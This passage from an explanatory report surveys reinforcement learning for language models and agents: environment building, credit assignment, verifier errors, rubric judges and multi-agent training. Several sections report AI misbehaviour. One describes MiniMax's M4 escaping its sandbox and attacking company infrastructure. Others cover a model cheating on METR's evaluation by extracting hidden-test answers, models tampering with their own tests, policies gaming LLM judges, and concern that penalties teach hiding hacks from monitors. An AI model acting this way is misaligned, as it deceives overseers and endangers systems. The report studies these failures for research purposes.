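Two studies of the models' internal workings reach different but compatible conclusions about what training changes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features (patterns of activity inside the network) whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour, though most of the reasoning features it tracked were already present in the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from November, finds that training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings can hold because a model can acquire a few new features without changing how it represents those errors.

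The evidence now suggests that most of the measured gain from RLVR is greater reliability, but that under suitable training some of it comes from solving problems that were previously out of reach. Yue and colleagues had not ruled this out. They did not test whether much longer or larger training would eventually overtake the base model, and they suggested that the limit might be partly due to the setting, in which a model writes a single answer and never interacts with an environment that could give it new experience.

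## Training models to act with tools, 2025–2026

A model that can call tools interacts with an environment, so each attempt, or rollout, is a sequence of turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the result. The model could not have known this result in advance, and uses it to decide what to do next. Much of the text in a rollout therefore comes from compilers, search engines or simulated customers. The reward usually arrives only once, at the end of a rollout that may last dozens of turns.

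An agent that edits a file or cancels a booking also changes the situation for everything that follows. Designers therefore have to build an environment (the task, the tools and data it needs, and the rule for scoring the outcome) and reset it before every attempt. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so all of them must start from the same state. Otherwise, a second attempt could succeed only because the first had already made the repair.

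### One training step for a coding agent

In one invented task, a calendar library rejects 29 February. The environment contains a bug report, a set of tests, and a container (an isolated copy of a small computer system) with the faulty library installed. Some tests fail now and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should keep passing.

The training system starts eight containers from one stored image and gives the model the bug report, a command line and a file editor in each. In one attempt, the model searches the code for "leap", opens a file, changes a line, runs the library, reads an error message, changes the line again and signals that it is finished. The verifier then runs the tests, which the model has not seen, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the GRPO formula gives each success an advantage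 of +1.29 and each failure −0.77.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, points out in describing its work on coding models that the share of tests passed can also serve directly as the reward, which avoids noise from human labels or a judging model. A fractional score helps when complete repairs are rare, because it distinguishes nearly correct attempts from poor ones. But if nine of ten tests pass before the agent starts, an agent that does nothing earns 0.9.

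Next comes the update. The rollout might hold 6,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 1,200 and the tools returned 4,800. A mask $m_t$ is 1 for every token that the model wrote and 0 for every other token. Leaving out the clip and the drift penalty, the update follows

$$A \sum_t m_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, tool results included. The model reads the tool output, but training does not reward or punish it for that output.

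The reason is visible in the probability of the whole attempt. If $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $a_t$ what the model writes and $o_t$ what the tool returns, then

$$P(\text{attempt}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Changing the model's parameters changes only the first factor. The compiler or search engine determines the second, so its gradient is zero, and including tool tokens in the loss would be a mathematical error. After a success, training on those tokens would also make the model more likely to write test results such as "12 tests passed" itself. After a failure, it would make the model worse at predicting real error messages.

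After the update, the system discards the eight containers, copies the new parameters to the machines that generate text, and starts the next tasks.

### Producing environments in bulk

A mathematics problem for RLVR needs a question and an answer, while a coding task needs a version of the software that installs and runs, plus tests that distinguish correct repairs from wrong ones. Writing thousands of coding tasks by hand would be slow, so developers now generate most of them from public code or with other models.

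Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, described one such pipeline in *Kimi K2* (2025). It collected more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories and had models generate over 20,000 more. Models then created agents with different sets of tools, wrote tasks with explicit success criteria, played the users, and simulated the tools' replies. A judging model kept only the attempts that met the criteria, and Moonshot used these as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning on software, Moonshot used real execution, turning GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them into tasks with runnable tests. Its system could keep over 10,000 sandboxes (isolated places to run code) open at once. Verifiers supplied the reward wherever a program could check the result. For open-ended requests, the model ranked its own answers in pairs against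 written criteria, and Moonshot kept updating its judgement by training it on tasks with checkable results. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a token budget.

Simulated tools are cheap and never break, but their behavior is a language model's prediction of what the real tools would do. Errors in that prediction matter less for demonstrations, which a judge can filter, than for reinforcement learning, where the policy has millions of chances to find them.

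DeepSeek avoided the problem by having an agent write the environments as working code. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the agent fills a small database for a type of task, such as travel planning, and writes functions that query it. It then proposes a task, along with a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution can access the database only through the functions, which ensures that the task can be solved with the tools the trainee will have. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, adding functions as needed. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip on which no hotel or restaurant repeats and the restaurant budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A few lines of code can check an itinerary, even though finding a valid one takes a long search.

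DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were a small part of a collection of about 85,000 tasks, most of which involved web search or software repair. For the repair tasks, another agent installed each project and ran its tests, and DeepSeek accepted the environment only if the original programmers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. The reward for agent tasks combined a rule-based check of the outcome, a penalty for length, and a score for keeping to one language. For general requests, a model graded the responses against criteria written for each prompt.

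NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Super covered many kinds of task, with 21 verifiers and about 1.2 million rollouts. This count isn't directly comparable to the 5.3 million attempts used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, more than four times as many, because a single software repair can include dozens of tool calls and a test run. The reward depended on the task's verifier, and using many verifiers makes it harder for the policy to do well by learning the quirks of any one of them.

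MiniMax reports much higher numbers. It said its M2.5 model trained in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments", while *Forge* (2026), MiniMax's February description of its training system, counts over 100,000 "scaffolds" and environments together. A scaffold is roughly what this account calls a harness. Neither figure measures how much the environments differed. Some of the variety came from questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, according to *MiniMax M2 Series 技术报告阅读*, reading notes on the M2 models by the blogger zrss. MiniMax kept the questions whose solution a script could test, and generated the container and test script for each. Office work needed a mixture of checks. A program can compare spreadsheet cells with the right values, but reports and slides went to a judging model with written criteria.

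Forge's reward for M2.5 combined test results with penalties for particular faults along the way, such as mixing languages or making malformed tool calls, and a bonus for finishing sooner in elapsed time. A token penalty would not have captured elapsed time, because an attempt that calls several tools at once can finish much sooner than one that writes the same number of tokens but calls its tools one after another. MiniMax reports that M2.5 completed a standard set of software repairs 37% faster than its predecessor, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the time reward's contribution.

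MiniMax unveiled its M4 model on 3 December 2026 and published *Forge V2.0* (2026) a day later. *Forge V2.0* describes reinforcement learning at a scale of 3 trillion parameters, a million tokens of context and 10,000 accelerators, and credits this training with the model's gains. The system can train a model inside agents built for the purpose and inside "black-box" agents, whose internal workings it does not control. These are MiniMax's own claims about the system's scale and capabilities, and they do not show how well the rewards matched what users want. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not independently verified the claims about M4's performance, and that MiniMax itself places M4 well behind the best models from outside China.

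MiniMax says that during development, M4 found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, chained them together, escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Environment designers normally assume that an agent's actions affect only a disposable copy of the environment. That assumption needs testing for a model with these abilities, because neither resetting the environment nor scoring the result would undo damage outside it.

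### Dividing credit among the steps of one attempt

GRPO gives every token in an attempt equal credit, which is a bigger problem in long attempts. When an agent fixes a bug, GRPO reinforces the edit that worked and also any time the agent spent reading the wrong file. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured how often steps get the wrong credit in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in training, about 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and about 65.3% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

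Giving every step equal credit can still work, given enough attempts. A useless step that appears equally often in successes and failures is reinforced about as much as it is discouraged, so the effects cancel over many attempts. But learning is slower, which is a particular problem for long attempts because they take the most compute to repeat.

Cheng and colleagues' answer, GraphGPO, pools the attempts at a task into a map. Whenever two attempts reach an identical state, the algorithm merges the two into a single point, and each action becomes an arrow from one point to the next. The distance $d(s)$ from a state to the goal is the cost of the cheapest route along the arrows, even if no single attempt took the whole route. An action that costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$ earns

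$$R = r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s') + c},$$

with $r_{\text{succ}}$ the reward for success and $\omega$ a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm then compares the actions taken from the same state in the way that GRPO compares whole attempts.

Suppose attempts took three different actions from the kitchen, with $\omega = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{succ}} = 1$. The first led to a state one step from the goal, the second to a state three steps away, and the third to a dead end, a state from which no attempt ever succeeded. GraphGPO counts a dead end as one step farther from the goal than the longest known distance, so if that distance is 4, the dead end is 5 steps away. The action itself adds one step, so the rewards are $0.9^2 = 0.81$, $0.9^4 = 0.66$ and $0.9^6 = 0.53$, which gives advantages of +1.27, −0.09 and −1.18. The first action gets credit even if the attempt that contained it later failed.

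GraphGPO needs states that recur across attempts. Attempts at a household game often reach the same states because the rooms and objects are limited, but two attempts at editing a large codebase seldom leave the files in exactly the same condition. An action from a state that occurs only once gets no advantage from the map of states, so GraphGPO keeps the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt in the sum. A state treated as a "dead end" may also have a way out that no attempt has found yet.

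The verifier itself is another source of information. Most verifiers combine several checks into one number, which discards the reason for a failure. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the verifier for "a red cotton shirt, size M, under $30" must check the product, colour, size and price. One could give a separate reward for each check passed. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and traces each check back to the actions relevant to it.

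VICT first requires programmers to split the verifier into its separate checks and to confirm that, put back together, they reproduce the original score. During an attempt it records which action changed, revealed or finalised the facts behind each check. For an attempt that did better than the group's average, it looks for a small set of checks without which the score would have been lower. For a worse attempt, it looks for checks whose repair would have raised the score. It then adjusts the advantage only at actions with a recorded link to those checks:

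$$A_t^{\text{final}} = A^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(A_t^{\text{VICT}}, -c, c).$$

Here $A^{\text{base}}$ is the usual advantage for the whole attempt, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $c$ limits its size. If an agent finds the right shirt and picks the right size but buys the wrong color, VICT can use the verifier's checks to treat the search differently from the purchase. Where the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, VICT leaves $A^{\text{base}}$ unchanged.

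The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rules for dividing credit. All the figures are their own.

| Rule for credit | ALFWorld, tasks completed | WebShop, purchases that meet every condition |
|---|---|---|
| Final score spread over all steps (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Separate reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| VICT with links assigned at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |

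Nearly the whole gain disappears in the last row, which uses the same checks and formula but attaches the corrections to arbitrary actions. Extra signal therefore helps little unless it credits the right actions. The separate rewards account for about 12 of the 17.5 points gained on WebShop, which suggests that a developer with access to the verifier's internals can get much of the benefit from the simpler method. The experiments did not include GraphGPO, so they don't show whether it performs better than VICT. GiGPO, an earlier method that also compares actions taken from the same state, reached 72.8% on WebShop by itself and 84.7% combined with VICT, barely more than VICT alone.

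VICT's links show that an action affected something the verifier checks, but not that the attempt would have failed without that action. Training also ran 12 to 17% slower on the two main benchmarks, and each adapter took between 6.5 and 11.5 hours to write. That is little work for two benchmarks, but at 6.5 hours each, adapters for DeepSeek's 1,827 generated environments would take close to 12,000 hours, unless the agent that writes each verifier also divides it into separable parts. When a judging model gives a single overall score, there may be no separate checks to trace.

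### Training on attempts from an older policy

Tool use also makes synchronous training less efficient. In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of attempts, the learner (the part of the system that computes updates) waits for all of them to finish, and the policy then waits for the new parameters before generating more. This works well enough when every answer takes about a minute. But if seven coding attempts finish in five minutes and the eighth takes an hour, most of the hardware sits idle for 55 minutes.

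In asynchronous training, the learner and the machines that generate attempts both run continuously. The learner takes attempts as they finish, and the generating machines keep using the parameters they last received. This is faster, but the learner trains on outdated data. An attempt that begins under version $v$ of the policy and reaches the learner at version $k$ has a lag of $k - v$. With an update every two minutes, a two-hour attempt arrives 60 versions late. It reflects what worked for the old policy, and the advantage computed from it may reinforce choices that the current policy would rarely face. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a lag of 2 or 8 versions for mathematics and 64 for tool use.

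The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, the same ratio that GRPO clips. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 counts 1.5 times, because the current policy would choose it 1.5 times as often. An exact correction for the whole attempt would multiply all these ratios together, but the product can quickly become very large. A thousand ratios of 1.01, for example, multiply to about 21,000. Weighting each token separately avoids this but is inexact, because it accounts for the choice of each token but not for how likely the current policy would be to reach that point in the attempt.

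Shen and colleagues distinguish this lag from a mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. The two perform the same calculation in slightly different ways, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. Importance sampling can handle the lag, which changes smoothly from update to update, but it does not remove the software mismatch, which fluctuates. After making the two calculations agree, Shen and colleagues report that their method, REINFORCE Zero, trained stably over 20,000 updates and learned at a lag of 64, with 2.40 times the throughput of a synchronous system that had the same correction. In June 2025, inclusionAI claimed a 2.77-fold speed-up for its earlier open system, *AReaL*, with results at least as good as those of synchronous training. Both figures come from the systems' own developers and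 use different baselines, so the larger one is not evidence that *AReaL* is faster.

Taking attempts in the order they finish creates a bias. Quick attempts come disproportionately from easy tasks and early failures, so a learner that takes the first results trains on a stretch of easy material and later a stretch of hard material. Forge limits this with a window over the queue of attempts. The learner may take any finished attempt inside the window, but it may not take newer ones from beyond the window while older ones are still running. A narrow window keeps the mix of tasks close to the intended one but brings back some of the waiting.

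When training Kimi K2, Moonshot paused long attempts that were unfinished at the end of a round and resumed them in the next, so a single attempt could contain output from several versions of the policy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek dropped failed attempts when the current policy differed too much from the one that produced them, but kept successful attempts however old they were. DeepSeek reasoned that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can push the update in the wrong direction.

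## What automatic checks measure and what they miss, 2025–2026

GraphGPO and VICT both rely on the verifier scoring attempts correctly, but verifiers sometimes accept wrong attempts or reject right ones. A verifier can also be right about the one property it checks while the agent fails to do what the designers wanted. Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no verifier, so developers use a model to judge the result.

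### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong attempt (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Most errors by mathematics answer checkers are false negatives, often because the answer uses an unexpected format or notation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

Software tests make both kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs to public Python projects, each with tests that the model does not see. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved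 consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond the description, as in one problem that described a single bug but tested for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 it did not audit may contain more. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

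OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so part of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

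These audits examined benchmarks, not training rewards. But Moonshot and DeepSeek build training environments from the same kind of material, so similar faults probably affect training too. Correct repairs go unrewarded when tests are too strict, and incorrect ones are rewarded when tests are too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automated attacker found known-incorrect repairs that passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

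### When a few errors make up most of the rewards

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and 2% of them, or 20, are right. The verifier accepts all 20, but it also accepts 5% of the 980 wrong attempts, or 49. Of the 69 attempts that earn a reward, 49 are wrong, which is 71%. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts is right, all of these pass, and a share $f$ of wrong attempts also passes, then

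$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rewarded}) = \frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With the same verifier, only 4.8% of rewarded attempts are wrong on a task that the model solves half the time. Testing a verifier on easy tasks is therefore a poor way to predict what it will reward on hard ones.

Training can still succeed with the 71% if the errors are random. Each wrong attempt then has a 5% chance of passing, so a wrong approach earns 0.05 on average and a right one earns 1. Over many attempts, training will favour the right one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises the effect of random errors in a single number,

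$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate},$$

which is 0.95 here. In its mathematical model, errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ is above zero. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes it worse.

Now suppose all 49 accepted failures contain the same mistake, which the tests never catch. The mistake always earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct solution, and is initially more than twice as common. GRPO therefore reinforces the mistake more in total than the correct solution. $J$ is still 0.95 at the start, but it no longer predicts the result of training.

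Models differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier for sums with decimals. In one run, the verifier also accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but once every answer earned the full reward, it had nothing more to learn from. In another run, the accepted word was "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect verifier,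 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". False negatives did much less harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier.

Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the verifier's false-positive rate was very low at the start. Measuring a verifier's accuracy before training therefore cannot rule out collapse, because the policy may learn to produce the rare wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

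Ordinary incomplete tests appear to do less damage, at least on a small scale. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong programs. Yet after 400 training steps, the two models' pass rates on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of false positives had not grown, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs. Zhang interprets this as training reinforcing mistakes the model already made, and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

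### The case for verifiers

A verifier takes little compute to run and gives the same attempt the same verdict each time, and a confident or friendly tone doesn't affect that verdict. This consistency makes its errors persistent but also easier to find. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This check also takes little compute, and it predicted which tasks would produce false rewards during training with a rank correlation of 0.80.

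Once developers find a fault, they can often fix it without new human ratings. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a different repair for answer checkers, in which a small language model rechecks answers that the rule has rejected. One system of this kind raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, but its developers did not report how often the second check accepted wrong answers.

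For tasks with a clear result, then, verifiers deserve their popularity, provided someone checks what they are accepting as training proceeds.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A test suite can also work exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. It checks a program's output, so an agent that finds the expected output somewhere in its environment can pass without writing a program that solves the problem.

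Cheating on automatic checks affects evaluation as well as training. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

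| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The highest estimate is more than twenty times as long as the lowest. Long tasks strongly influence the estimate, and The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol's software and research abilities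 were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR tested a finished model, so its results do not show which training rewards, if any, taught Sol to cheat. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies how hacking begins during training, in an environment where the model can tamper with its own tests. According to *Checking the Checkers*, two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first imitated written solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their success at the real task collapsed. The hacking also carried over to other coding benchmarks. A developer who collects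 demonstrations by keeping every attempt that passed could easily include a few hacks. Keeping only demonstrations that really solved the task prevented the models from learning to hack from them.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned well beyond the task. Zhang cites this finding as a reason to take even hard-to-notice reward errors seriously. One possible remedy is to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that learning to hack won't change the rest of its behaviour.

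*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests this remedy on Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present hacking in this way, then used GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. They trained control models in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. The documents did "not inoculate against emergent misalignment from reward hacking", as the paper's full title states. If learning to hack causes the wider misbehaviour, closing loopholes before training is the more direct protection. In one evaluation of tool-using agents cited by *Checking the Checkers*, stricter grading reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts with no loss of task success.

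Penalising every hack that a monitor detects could teach the policy to hide its hacks better instead of stopping them. METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought (its written reasoning), because doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR also warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may only have learned to evade detection.

### Rubrics and model judges

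Asking a model judge for a score from 1 to 10 leaves it to decide what matters. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt, each with a weight. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but a safe answer recommends only about 150 at first. A shortened rubric, with the weights used in training, might contain these criteria:

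- uses the right formula (1.0)
- recommends about 150 units (1.0)
- explains why only part of the calculated amount is given (0.7)
- uses the patient's data (0.7)
- warns about correcting too fast (0.9)

The weights add up to 4.3. An answer that meets only the second, third and fifth criteria scores 2.6/4.3 = 0.60. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data but recommends all 780 units, about five times the safe amount, still scores 1.7/4.3 = 0.40. If the other attempts in its GRPO group average 0.30, training will reinforce this answer.

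Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of using the formula. Compared with training on plain 1-to-10 scores, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They separately compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts.

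| Basis for the judge's score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest scores, so a large part of the benefit comes from giving the judge expert information in any form. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because those questions have fixed answers.

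Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check on the final answer would miss.

LLM judges are much easier to fool than a rule that compares answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, in up to 35% of cases. Policies also learn to exploit these weaknesses. In one run described in *Checking the Checkers*, about 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as a stock opening phrase with no answer. Training a judge to reject known tricks works well against those tricks, but a new search found others that still fooled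 judges trained this way 9 to 31% of the time.

A policy may take a while to find a judge's weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to see when policies would begin exploiting them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that was not told about the biases detected the hacking in all six runs.

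*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, examined how rubric rewards go wrong over a whole training run. It compared GPT-4o-mini, the judge from the earlier experiments, with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge. At each checkpoint, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected. With the weaker judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

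The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In training with the weak judge, that likelihood stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores.

Some problems remained with a better judge because the rubrics themselves were incomplete. The panel also compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and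 2.91 for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that either required checking whether a claim was true or penalised something unwanted. This imbalance may explain why answers became longer and contained more false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that explanation by changing the weights. They also ran each configuration only once and relied on models for the quality ratings. Adding more negative criteria might not be enough, since removing them made no difference to the HealthBench score in an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. They suggested that a model writing a rubric struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make.

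## One reward for several agents and the problem of dividing credit, 2025–2026

When several agents work on a task together, designers have to divide credit for the final score among agents as well as among steps. Suppose one agent collects sources for a report, a second writes it and a third checks it. The designers can give all three the same score for the finished report (a *team reward*) or score each agent for its own part (an *individual reward*). A team reward is easier to set up, because the team's result can be scored the same way as a single agent's. Individual rewards give each agent more information about its own work, but someone has to decide how much to reward good sources when the report is bad.

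### The first teams trained together

Developers of early language model teams used prompts to give each model a role but didn't train the models to work together. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama 3.1-8B to work in sequence. A generator answers a question, a critic looks for faults in the answer, and a refiner reads both and writes the final answer, which is the only output compared with the correct answer.

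To estimate what each agent contributed, the researchers sampled three answers to every question, three critiques of every answer and three refinements for every critique, which gives 27 final answers. A critique's value is the share of its refinements that are correct, and an answer's value is the average over its critiques. If an answer's three critiques lead to 3, 2 and 1 correct refinements, the critiques are worth 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33, and the answer is worth 0.67. Any output worth more than 0.5 counts as good, so a wrong first answer can count as good if the other agents usually correct it. The researchers then trained each agent to imitate its own good outputs, and also trained the critic and refiner with DPO on pairs of good and bad outputs.

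The trained team scored 57.25% on MATH and 90.50% on GSM8K, compared with 49.50% and 84.25% for one untrained model. But the team ran three times per question and took a majority vote. An untrained team with the same vote scored 53.50% and 87.00%, so training accounts for about 3.5 to 4 points. Scores varied between test runs by a standard deviation of 1.5 to 4 points. Replacing any one trained agent with its untrained version lowered the MATH score by 2 to 3 points.

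Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained agents to debate. Each agent first answers alone, then reads everyone's answers and answers again in later rounds. A separately trained model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. If $v_{t,i}$ is that estimate for agent $i$'s answer in round $t$, and $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average over all agents in a later round $t'$, the agent's reward for its answer is the expected value of

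$$R_{t,i} = \frac{v_{t,i} + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rounds count. With $\gamma = 1$ and one round to go, an answer that scores 0.2 but leads to answers averaging 0.9 earns 0.55. The reward is therefore partly individual and partly shared, and a wrong answer still earns something if it helps the others.

When three copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, debated GSM8K math problems without debate training, their accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.0% over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0% for copies trained to debate a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Since that training contained no mathematics, the gain is good evidence that the agents had learned something about using one another's answers. Training the agents to imitate good debates did not produce this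 gain. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best debates, accuracy in the last round fell to 52.5%.

Park and colleagues also used a simple game to explain why agents should learn together. An agent can give a conventional answer worth $r_{\text{ind}}$, or share an unfinished idea worth less by itself, $r_{\text{col}}$, that may help the team reach a solution worth 1. If its partner shares ideas with probability $\pi$, sharing pays only when

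$$(1 - r_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \;\ge\; r_{\text{ind}} - r_{\text{col}}.$$

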